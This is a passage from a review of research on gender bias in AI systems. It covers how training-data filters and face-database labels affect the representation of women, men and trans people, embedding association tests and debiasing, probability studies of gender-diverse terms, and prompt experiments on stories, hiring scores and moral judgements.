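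The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
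| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, and the FastText classifier removed them almost three times as often. Dolma's developers used the FastText classifier, but it removed fewer than 1% of the mentions of women, so it cannot explain much of the shortage of women that Thaler and colleagues found in Dolma. For Perspective, the difference between women and men is too small to matter.

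Quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, and they removed far more text. Going by the table, C4's blocklist would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the classifier based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the second result less weight because quality classifiers are poor at removing harmful text. More than 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged survived the Wikipedia-based classifier. This is a fair objection to using quality classifiers for safety, but they still affect who remains in the data more than the blocklist does.

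Sexual content explains at least part of the gap in the other filters. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women in the flagged sentences, though it was not in the top five before filtering. Men's occupations hardly changed. Some matches were probably mistakes, since the most frequent hits for C4's blocklist included "dick", which is also a man's name, and those for HateBase included "married to", which is common in biographies.

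Two developers who both "remove toxic text" may remove sentences about different people if they use different classifiers. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. All these figures cover only people with a Wikidata entry, and the study compares only men and women, so it provides little evidence about private individuals and none about nonbinary people.

### The case for filtering, and its cost

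Developers have good reasons to filter out the abusive material that earlier audits found in web datasets. It harms the people pictured and can teach a model to produce more of it. Hong and colleagues point to the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people, including teenage girls.

A filter built for another purpose can leave abusive material in a dataset. The pornography that Birhane and colleagues found in LAION-400M had passed the CLIP filter because an explicit picture with an accurate description counts as a good match. Filters built to remove such material can also miss some of it. DataComp's developers had run one before Hong and colleagues sampled roughly 400,000 image-text pairs, but the team still found 4,104 pairs from websites in categories such as pornography and extremism. The CLIP filter then kept 1,038 of them.

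The trade-off is sharpest for words that people use both for an identity and to label pornography. In *SoUnD Framework* (2024), Díaz, Dev and colleagues examined this in LAION-400M with one classifier that detects sexual images and another that sorts text by topic. The leading topics for "lesbian" were all pornographic, and pornography was also among the top three for "gay" and "bisexual". The leading topics for "queer" were LGBT subjects, event listings and online images, and those for "transgender" were LGBT subjects, social issues and discrimination. However, the older word "transsexual", which Díaz and colleagues describe as generally derogatory, had strong sexual associations.

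A model trained on these pairs could learn to sexualise lesbians and to associate trans people mainly with controversy and mistreatment. However, "heterosexuality" also appeared mostly in pornographic contexts. One likely reason is that people seldom mention in an ordinary caption that someone is straight.

Díaz and colleagues estimate that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. The remaining pictures would be less sexualised but far fewer, so the filter would reduce a stereotype while increasing omission. Developers could then add more everyday pictures of the group to make up the loss. They could instead keep the sexual content and tag it, so that a model learns to recognise it and developers can limit how much the model generates. Díaz and colleagues present their analysis as a demonstration of an auditing method and did not train a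 model to compare these options.

### What companies disclose

It is hard to tell how far these findings apply to current commercial models. The 2025 benchmark shows that well-known filters still remove women and men at different rates when applied to a recent crawl. It does not show which companies use those filters or what thresholds they set. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release their filter code. They found no mention of filtering harmful content from the pretraining data in the reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. The report on Google's Gemma said only that the developers had used simple rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text.

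Those reports date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones they describe. Outsiders can repeat the measurements in this section for open models such as Olmo 3, but not for commercial models, because they don't have the filters or the data from before and after filtering.

### Two-category gender labels

The labels that a dataset's makers assign can still leave out someone whose picture passes every filter. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) studied the documentation of 92 image databases that appeared in research on face analysis between 2014 and 2019. Of these, 33 labeled every image by gender, another 25 only summarized the gender or race of the people in the collection, and 34 did neither.

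Nearly all the labels were versions of "male" and "female". One database labeled 5% of its faces "unsure", which describes the annotator's doubt, not the person's identity. Another, PubFig, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman", with no label for other women or for attractive men.

Only four of the 33 databases came with a description of how annotators had assigned gender, and only two of those cited a source for the categories. For PubFig, three online workers judged each image, and the developers kept a label only if all three agreed. Gender labels in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits, were based on names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and appearance. Its developers used two categories because the systems they wanted to test did.

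If annotators must label a nonbinary person "male" or "female", either label misgenders the person. If developers keep only unanimous labels, they may drop a person from the labelled data because annotators disagreed about that person's gender. IBM's Diversity in Faces used a score between 0 and 1 in addition to two-category labels, but a score of 0.5 places a person halfway between male and female and cannot record that they are neither.

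A trans woman's label may be wrong if annotators do not see her as a woman, or if it was copied from a profile that predates her transition. Even a correct label does not show that she is trans, so nobody can use the database to check whether a classifier works as well for trans women as for cisgender women. Such checks matter because, as Scheuerman and colleagues note, earlier tests found that face-analysis systems misclassified trans people more often.

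Wrong labels can also hide a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 faces, ten of them of nonbinary people whom annotators have labelled male or female. A classifier that reproduces every label will score 100% while misgendering all ten. The same problem affects audits of filters. Hong and colleagues could search text for the word "transgender", but the software they used on faces recognised only male and female.

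Only one of the 92 databases discussed trans people. Its makers collected faces of people undergoing hormone therapy to test whether recognition software could still identify them. The makers defined being transgender by this treatment, which leaves out trans people who do not take hormones, and treated a change in appearance as a technical obstacle.

Adding categories would help only if people reported their own gender, because annotators cannot see that someone is nonbinary. Researchers can ask volunteers for this information, but not everyone in millions of pictures collected from the web. A database that records who is trans could also make discrimination easier. Scheuerman and colleagues cite interviews in which trans people feared that others would use face analysis to discriminate against them.

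## Measuring gender associations inside models

Researchers can find out what a model has learned about gender by reading its answers or examining the numbers inside it. Counting the people in a dataset shows only what a model could have learned from it.

### The analogy test

The first studies of gender associations inside models examined word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program computes them from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. "Coffee" and "tea" get similar lists because people write about them in similar ways. In the 2010s, developers used embeddings in web search, résumé analysis and many other kinds of language software.

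Subtracting one word's list of numbers from another's gives a direction, and some directions have a clear meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so arithmetic can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried such puzzles on a popular embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News. When they replaced "king" with "computer programmer", the answer was "homemaker".

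One striking analogy proves little, so the team wrote a program to produce them systematically. It gives each pair of words *x* and *y* the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y)

where cos is cosine similarity, the measure that CLIP filters use to compare pictures with text. The score is close to 1 when the step from *y* to *x* runs in the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". Pairs that are too far apart in meaning score zero.

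Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of 150 analogies. At least half of them saw a gender stereotype in 29 analogies, including "nurse" and "surgeon", and "sewing" and "carpentry". At least half rated 72 analogies as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". The program searches for pairs that differ by gender, so 29 in 150 is not the rate of stereotyping in the embedding as a whole.

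A broader check measured where occupations fell between "she" and "he" in the Google News embedding. Their positions had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each occupation was. They also had a correlation of 0.81 with the positions in a second embedding, made from web pages with a different method, so the pattern was not limited to Google News.

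Embeddings also partly avoid the problem that writers mention gender mainly when it is unexpected. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", but the embedding places "nurse" closer to words for women because it draws on all the words that appear around "nurse".

The team then tried to remove the stereotypes. They estimated a gender direction *g* from ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and subtracted each neutral word's component in that direction:

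w′ = w − (w · g)g

They rescaled the result to its original length and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Someone still has to decide which words should be neutral. After the adjustment, "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", while "queen" is still associated with women.

### The association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair ideas, such as women with family and men with careers. A faster response suggests a stronger association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) designed a version for word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

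The test needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For example, *X* could hold men's names, *Y* women's names, *A* career words and *B* family words. The association of a single word *w* is

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where the first mean covers every word *a* in *A* and the second every word *b* in *B*. The effect size is

d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / standard deviation of s(w)

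where the means cover the words in *X* and *Y*, and the standard deviation covers both sets together. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Name | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| Amy | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The men's names average +0.08 and the women's −0.06, a gap of 0.14. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.073, gives an effect size *d* of about 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. If every score in the last column were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.92. A high *d* therefore shows that the two sets of names separate cleanly, even if the gap between them is small.

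To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the test splits the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Four names can be split in only six ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. Caliskan and colleagues used eight names for each gender, which allows 12,870 groupings.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.81 for linking men's names with careers and women's with family, 1.06 for linking men with mathematics and women with the arts, and 1.24 for linking men with science and women with the arts. The original tests on people found effect sizes of 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of numbers, because the "subjects" in their test are words.

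Across 50 occupations, the strength of the embedding's association between an occupation's name and women also correlated at 0.90 with women's share of US workers in that occupation in 2015. An embedding that looks biased because it doesn't associate occupations equally with women and men can therefore still reflect workforce statistics accurately.

*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* adapted the method to study omission. It compared words for people in general, such as "person", with words for women and words for men, and found that they were closer to the words for men.

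*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the association test to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and web text in 75 languages. But languages are difficult to compare because grammar affects the scores. In Spanish, words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, and the usual test words for both science and art are nearly all grammatically feminine.

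The results also depend on which words a researcher picks. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a mathematical proof that the test systematically overestimates bias, and advises treating the test's results with caution.

### A century of text

Researchers can also track how associations change by training a separate embedding on text from each period. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used embeddings of American English for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. They compared the average distance of occupations from words for women with their average distance from words for men.

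In a modern embedding trained on Google News, women's share of an occupation's workforce explained about half the variation in its gender association (r² = 0.499). The relationship was weaker in the historical embeddings, where r² was as low as 0.123, but it held in every decade. Occupations as a whole were closer to words for men than to words for women, but this bias shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered them. Even occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to words for men in every decade.

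The team then tested whether embeddings contain stereotypes that workforce figures cannot explain. Crowd workers rated how stereotypically female each job is. Their ratings explained 66% of the variation in the jobs' gender associations in the modern embedding, while the jobs' actual shares of women explained 45%. Jobs that the crowd rated as more female than their workforce would suggest also tended to be more female in the embedding, with a correlation of 0.81. In a joint analysis of both measures in the study's 2017 preprint, the ratings still predicted the embedding's associations but the workforce shares no longer did.

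The adjectives associated with women and men also changed, with the largest shift between neighbouring decades coming between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was not in the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" became more closely linked with women. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved slowly from men towards women after 1960, and would have become neutral shortly after 2020 if that rate had continued. Words for physical appearance showed no clear change.

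These trends describe published writing, not public opinion. Garg and colleagues compared the adjectives with surveys from 1977 and 1990 and found a statistically significant but weak correlation, with r² as low as 0.095. They caution against reading much into the rank of any single word.

### What debiasing leaves behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that gender also affects the similarity between supposedly neutral words. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much of this pattern remains after debiasing.

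They examined Bolukbasi's method and GN-GloVe, which trains an embedding so that most gender information ends up in the last number of each word's list, where users can remove it. For each method, they took the 500 words most associated with women in the original embedding and the 500 most associated with men, excluding words with a gender by definition, such as "mother". They used a program to sort the debiased words into two clusters without giving it any information about gender. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict whether another 4,000 had originally been associated with women or men. Guessing would be right about half the time.

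| Test | Bolukbasi's method, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Debiasing barely changed how close gender-neutral words were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that these associations are more likely to cause discrimination than the analogies that attracted attention. A résumé classifier that never sees an applicant's gender could still learn to prefer men by favoring words that are more common in men's applications. The experiments show that software can still use the gender information, but they didn't measure how often it does.

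### Internal scores and behaviour in use

Much of the research on embeddings assumed that a lower bias score would make the software built on them fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested that assumption on two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. If a nurse treats a farmer "because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a biased system may choose the nurse. The second was detecting hate speech in tweets, where a system can be less accurate for tweets aimed at one group than at another.

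The team trained embeddings in English and Spanish, then used two methods to create less biased and more biased versions. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that fit the stereotype, to reduce bias, or sentences that contradict it, to increase bias. The other moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or closer together after training. For each version, the team calculated the association score, built a system on the embedding and measured how unequally the system performed.

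Across hundreds of models, the two measures had no reliable relationship. Their correlation was moderately high in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore recommend testing the application itself.

Part of the mismatch came from the words used to calculate the association scores. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from the application tests. The correlation with bias in coreference became moderate to high, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even when the association score was zero, the coreference systems had a gap of around 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

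*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar problem in a later kind of language model. An internal measure that had correlated strongly with behaviour lost nearly all its predictive power when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). A score from inside a model can therefore show that an association exists, but only a test of the finished system can show whether that association causes harm. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that internal tests can also disagree with one another.

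### Trans and gender-diverse identities

The embedding tests above place every word somewhere between women and men, so they cannot measure how a model represents nonbinary people. A survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology found that over 93% also treated gender as binary (cited in Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025, *Gender Trouble in Language Models*).

Hafner and colleagues measured word probabilities instead of embeddings. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. The team completed the sentence "The person who has testosterone is" with "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" or "two-spirit", and recorded the probability of each ending. "Genderqueer" and "genderfluid" are identities outside the binary, and some Indigenous people in North America identify as "two-spirit". For terms made of several tokens, the team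 multiplied the tokens' probabilities.

They did this for ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female, including "prostate", "uterus" and "XX chromosomes". The 16 models had between 60.5 million and 70.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Every model favoured the conventional links between sex and gender. The largest GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models gave the conventional answer the highest probability for most of the ten characteristics, and the largest Llama and Mistral models did so for all ten. No model ever ranked a term other than "a man" or "a woman" first.

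To compare models, the team used a score that rises when conventional endings, such as "testosterone" with "a man", become more likely relative to all the others. The score was 0.42 for the smallest T5 model and 3.22 for Mixtral, a Mistral model with 46.7 billion parameters. Across the 16 models, the correlation between score and model size was 0.89. The model families also differ in age and training data, which could explain some of this correlation, but the largest model in each family scored higher than the smallest.

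The score rises if a model matches men and women more strictly with particular bodies, and also if it gives terms such as "nonbinary" a lower probability after every characteristic. A separate comparison supports the first explanation. Replacing "estrogen" with "testosterone", or a typically female trait with its male counterpart, raised the probability of "a man" more consistently in larger models. Larger models showed no consistent pattern for the trans and gender-diverse terms.

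A model can recognise a word and still give it a low probability, so the team needed a baseline. They generated 50 random nouns, removed three that describe people, and completed the same sentences with the remaining 47, which included "windscreen", "courthouse" and "watermelon". A model that treats "genderfluid" as a description of a person should give it a higher probability than a typical noun from this list.

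Several models gave some or all of five trans and gender-diverse terms a lower probability than the median noun. The largest T5 model did so consistently for all five, and Mixtral did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Hafner and colleagues conclude that some models have no meaningful representation of these words, which would be a form of erasure.

The T5 models were trained on C4, whose blocklist removed many pages about sexual minorities. This filtering may have contributed to the result, but testing that would require training the same model on unfiltered text.

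The last experiment concerned illness. The team completed sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with 110 terms, 40 for mental health conditions and 70 for physical ones. They compared each probability with the one for a man:

LPR = log P(illness | gender term) − log P(illness | "a man")

If the probability of "depression" is 0.004 after "nonbinary" and 0.001 after "a man", the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. A negative logarithm would mean the illness is less likely after "nonbinary". Some gender terms might raise or lower the probability of every illness, so the team compared the log ratios for mental conditions with those for physical ones.

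Trans and gender-diverse terms consistently shifted the models towards mental conditions. "A woman" had a similar effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. Body dysmorphia ranked among the three conditions most strongly linked with a term eight times, and post-traumatic stress disorder, panic disorder and anorexia were also common. The list of mental conditions is broad and includes autism, learning disability and insomnia.

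### Accurate association or bias?

A critic could object that most people with a uterus are women, or that this is part of the meaning of "woman". On either view, "a woman" is a correct completion of the sentence, and larger models score higher because they have learned English better. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly treated the analogy between "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer as appropriate.

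Hafner and colleagues reply that this confuses bodies with gender, since the analogy implies that nobody with ovaries uses "he". Strictly linking womanhood to the ability to conceive excludes trans women and harms cisgender women who cannot or do not want to become pregnant. The researchers also draw on gender theory to argue that language shapes what people can imagine as well as describing what exists, so a model that repeats the most common pattern helps to maintain it.

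This reply gives a reason to want a different standard, but it does not show that the models exaggerate the pattern. A model could rank "a woman" first after "uterus" and still give "a man" and "nonbinary" probabilities that match the proportions of people with a uterus who are men or nonbinary. The study did not compare the probabilities with population figures or the training text, so its results do not show whether larger models are more biased or more accurate by those standards.

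The finding on missing representations does not depend on this dispute, because "genderqueer", unlike "windscreen", describes a person whatever someone thinks "woman" means. The evidence still has a weakness, because rare words tend to have low probabilities and the random nouns include common ones such as "apartment" and "condition". A model might also give "two-spirit" a low probability and still explain it correctly when asked. A stronger test would use nouns that are equally rare in the training data and ask the model what each term means.

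If trans people receive some mental health diagnoses more often than others do, part of the association with illness may reflect real differences, perhaps including the effects of discrimination. Hafner and colleagues did not compare their findings with medical evidence. They did identify some links as spurious. For example, GPT-2 assigned "coronavirus" a lower probability after every trans and gender-diverse term, although its training text ends in 2017, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

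A doctor who relies on an average, even an accurate one, can misjudge an individual patient. Hafner and colleagues warn of diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician blames a physical symptom on a patient's mental health and delays treatment. They did not test whether any model makes this mistake. Earlier research found a weak link between internal scores and behaviour, so the risk needs a direct test with medical cases.

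All 16 models are old by the standards of late 2026. The RoBERTa and T5 models were trained on text up to about 2019, and the Llama and Mistral models on text up to about 2023. The study used base versions of Llama and Mistral, so the results do not show how post-training affects these associations. Developers of commercial chatbots often do not share the full word probabilities that this method needs, so most studies of those systems use what the models write, such as stories about workers or scores for résumés.

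## Prompt experiments on how language models portray women and men

Prompt experiments need only a model's answers, so researchers can run them on commercial chatbots as well as open models.

### Paired prompts and open prompts

A paired experiment uses two prompts that are identical except for gender. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* gives the example of two loan applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a woman or a man. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers repeat each version or use many pairs, then compare the averages. A consistent difference between the averages must come from the gender in the prompt.

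In an open experiment, researchers give the model a prompt that doesn't specify gender, such as a request for a story about an engineer, and record which gender the model gives the character. Equal treatment is an obvious standard for judging loan applications, but researchers have to choose a reference point before they can call the share of women among fictional engineers too low or too high.

Early experiments used short sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, as in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". WinoBias, a set of test sentences from 2018, similarly pairs occupations with pronouns, and *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* notes that many later studies relied on it. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek and Dockum, 2023) used different sentences because WinoBias was probably in the training data of newer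 models. The four models tested were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that fits the stereotype for the person's gender. Their answers ignored the ambiguity 95% of the time, although they correctly identified it when asked about it directly.

Those models are now obsolete, and a choice between a doctor and a nurse is weak evidence of how a model writes a story or gives advice. Many newer experiments therefore examine longer answers.

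### Animal stories with almost no female characters

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, studied stories about talking animals. They expected that developers had trained their models to avoid bias in stories about doctors or flight attendants, but not in stories about bears. They gave six models lines such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals and four settings, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Repeating each combination 50 times produced 23,800 stories.

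A program then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, with an average F1 score of 0.95 on 200 stories that the team had labelled by hand. The animal was "he" in 40.6% of the stories and "she" in 2.2%. Just over half of the female characters were cats. Another 38.2% of the stories used neutral pronouns, nearly always "it" rather than "they", so they did little to include nonbinary characters. The remaining 19% used no pronoun, only a phrase such as "the pig".

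Two earlier counts allow a comparison between the models and people. For The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), Walsh and a team of journalists recorded the gender of more than 800 animals in about 300 popular children's books. They also asked about 1,300 volunteers to complete the sentence about the river, without telling them the experiment was about gender.

| Source | Male | Female | Neither | Female share of gendered characters |
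|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 32% |
| Human volunteers | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| Six models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 5% |

On average, the models wrote "he" about as often as the volunteers did, but "she" only a sixth as often. Women's share of the gendered characters fell from about 25% to 5%. It would have stayed near 25% if the models had replaced "he" and "she" with neutral wording at equal rates, so almost all the neutral wording replaced female characters.

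Results varied widely between models. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male and Gemini 2.5 made 63% male. Olmo 3 made only 12% male and left 85% without a gender. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female characters, at 3.8%. Changing the temperature or setting made little difference.

The volunteers were readers of The Pudding, so they do not represent the public, and they saw a slightly different introduction to the task. These differences are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap, especially since more women than men took part. Walsh suspects the gap arises because companies train their models to use neutral wording in ambiguous cases, which avoids an obvious stereotype but also removes female characters. The experiment did not test this explanation.

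### Direct questions and generated media in four countries

A model can also give a reasonable answer to a question about gender and then write something quite different. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States for *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. Respondents rated who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country, from −2 for "almost always men" to +2 for "almost always women".

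The team asked eight models the same questions. In separate prompts, they asked the models to generate material for films, podcasts and other media about, for example, an Indian person working as a cook. These prompts never mentioned gender, and another model identified the main character's gender.

When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers close to the local survey results, with an average correlation of 0.81. In generated media, gender scores across all eight models moved 0.72 points towards men. For the five general-purpose models, men's share rose from 44% in the direct answers to 66% in the media. The change was largest for cooks, from 16% to 79%. These percentages are approximate because the team had to convert verbal answers into shares, for example by counting "most often men" as 75% men.

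Most of the shift outside the United States appeared in local languages. English prompts about people in India, Kenya and Nigeria produced no significant shift, so a developer who tested only in English would miss the problem. The shift was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba as in English, and roughly twice as large in Swahili, but it did not appear in Hausa. Hindi marks gender on many verbs while Yoruba has no separate words for "he" and "she", so grammar does not easily explain the pattern.

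Kazemi and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Asking for balanced representation, or telling the model not to default to a male protagonist, made seven of the eight models overrepresent women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this overrepresentation but did not reliably bring the models closer to the survey.

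Like workforce statistics, the survey records patterns that some respondents may want to change, so it is not a neutral standard. The team also recruited through Facebook, which skews the sample towards younger and more urban people, and surveyed only 30 Americans.

### Scores for job applicants

Experiments with résumés use a method from research on human employers, in which researchers send out similar applications under different names. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) first applied it to OpenAI's GPT in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes how they later extended the work to five models and about 361,000 invented résumés. They assigned education, skills and work experience at random and chose names that suggest a gender and a race. Each model scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

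All five models gave women higher scores than men with equal qualifications. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average gap was about 0.45 points, but this average hides differences by race, including a penalty for Black men. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. The gap between women and men was 0.68 points among Black applicants and 0.22 points among white applicants.

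A difference of half a point out of 100 can change who passes an employer's cut-off, because some applicants score just below it. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of the résumés would pass, the scores would make a white woman 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than a white man. A Black woman would be 1.7 points more likely to pass than a white man, and a Black man 1.4 points less likely. The preference for women appeared in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

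Other teams found a similar bias. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models slightly favoured women and applicants who were not white. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the largest bias in healthcare.

Not all the results agree. In an experiment described by the University of Washington, three models ranked résumés and favoured names associated with women only 11% of the time. Either the task or the models could explain the contradiction, since this experiment used different models and had them rank résumés instead of scoring them one at a time.

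If a model lowers its scores equally for résumés with women's and men's names, comparing the two groups will show no gap even though names affect the scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. Some models gave lower scores when a résumé had a woman's or a man's name, while others gave higher ones. On one human-resources résumé, a Claude model raised its scores for both genders, and a DeepSeek model raised them only for women.

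### Harsher judgements of men

In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to people who describe their own bad behaviour. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios about conflicts with a partner or in public. Several language models wrote the scenarios without genders, and other models checked them for gender cues. The team then made two versions of each scenario. In one pair, a beekeeper has paid for a market stand with money meant for the bees' winter sugar and tells a partner to trust the decision. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, while the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend.

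Ten models answered both versions, and Gemini 3 Pro rated the language of each answer. In conflicts with a partner, answers to men contained on average 3.3 more punitive words than answers to women and rated the behaviour 0.40 points more severe on a five-point scale. Answers to women showed more empathy and more often explained the behaviour instead of condemning it. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 for how much each answer blamed the person asking.

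| Model | Partner conflict, man | Partner conflict, woman | Public conflict, man | Public conflict, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |

Across all ten models, the gap in blame was about 23 points in conflicts with a partner and 6 points in public ones. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the rater, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who did not know the genders mostly agreed with the ratings on a sample of 200 pairs.

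In the partner scenarios, a male wrongdoer always has a female victim and a female wrongdoer always has a male one, so the models could be responding to harm done to a woman as well as to misconduct by a man. In the public scenarios, the other person has no stated gender, which may partly explain why the gap is smaller there. Testing same-sex couples would help separate the two effects.

The results partly fit the argument that men need sterner warnings because a man's aggression towards a partner is more likely to cause serious injury. Among the partner conflicts, the gaps in punitive wording and severity were largest for minor violence. But the gap in blame was smallest for violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. Physical danger cannot easily explain why a man should take more of the blame for reading someone's messages.

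### Different models, opposite results

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* gave ten recent models the same two tasks. In the first, the models imagined the writer of a childish sentence, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and gave the writer a name, age and gender. There were 20 feminine sentences and 20 matching masculine ones, and each model answered every sentence ten times. The study scored each sentence by the average distance between the answer and the stereotype:

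I = mean |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

A girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a nonbinary writer as 0.5. The index is 0 if a model always pairs the doll with a girl, and 1 if it always pairs the doll with a boy.

In the second task, the models were asked whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They answered each version 50 times, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the results of the first task and of the questions on abuse for six of the models.

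| Model | Index, feminine sentences | Index, masculine sentences | Abuse of a woman | Abuse of a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 1.04 | 6.10 |
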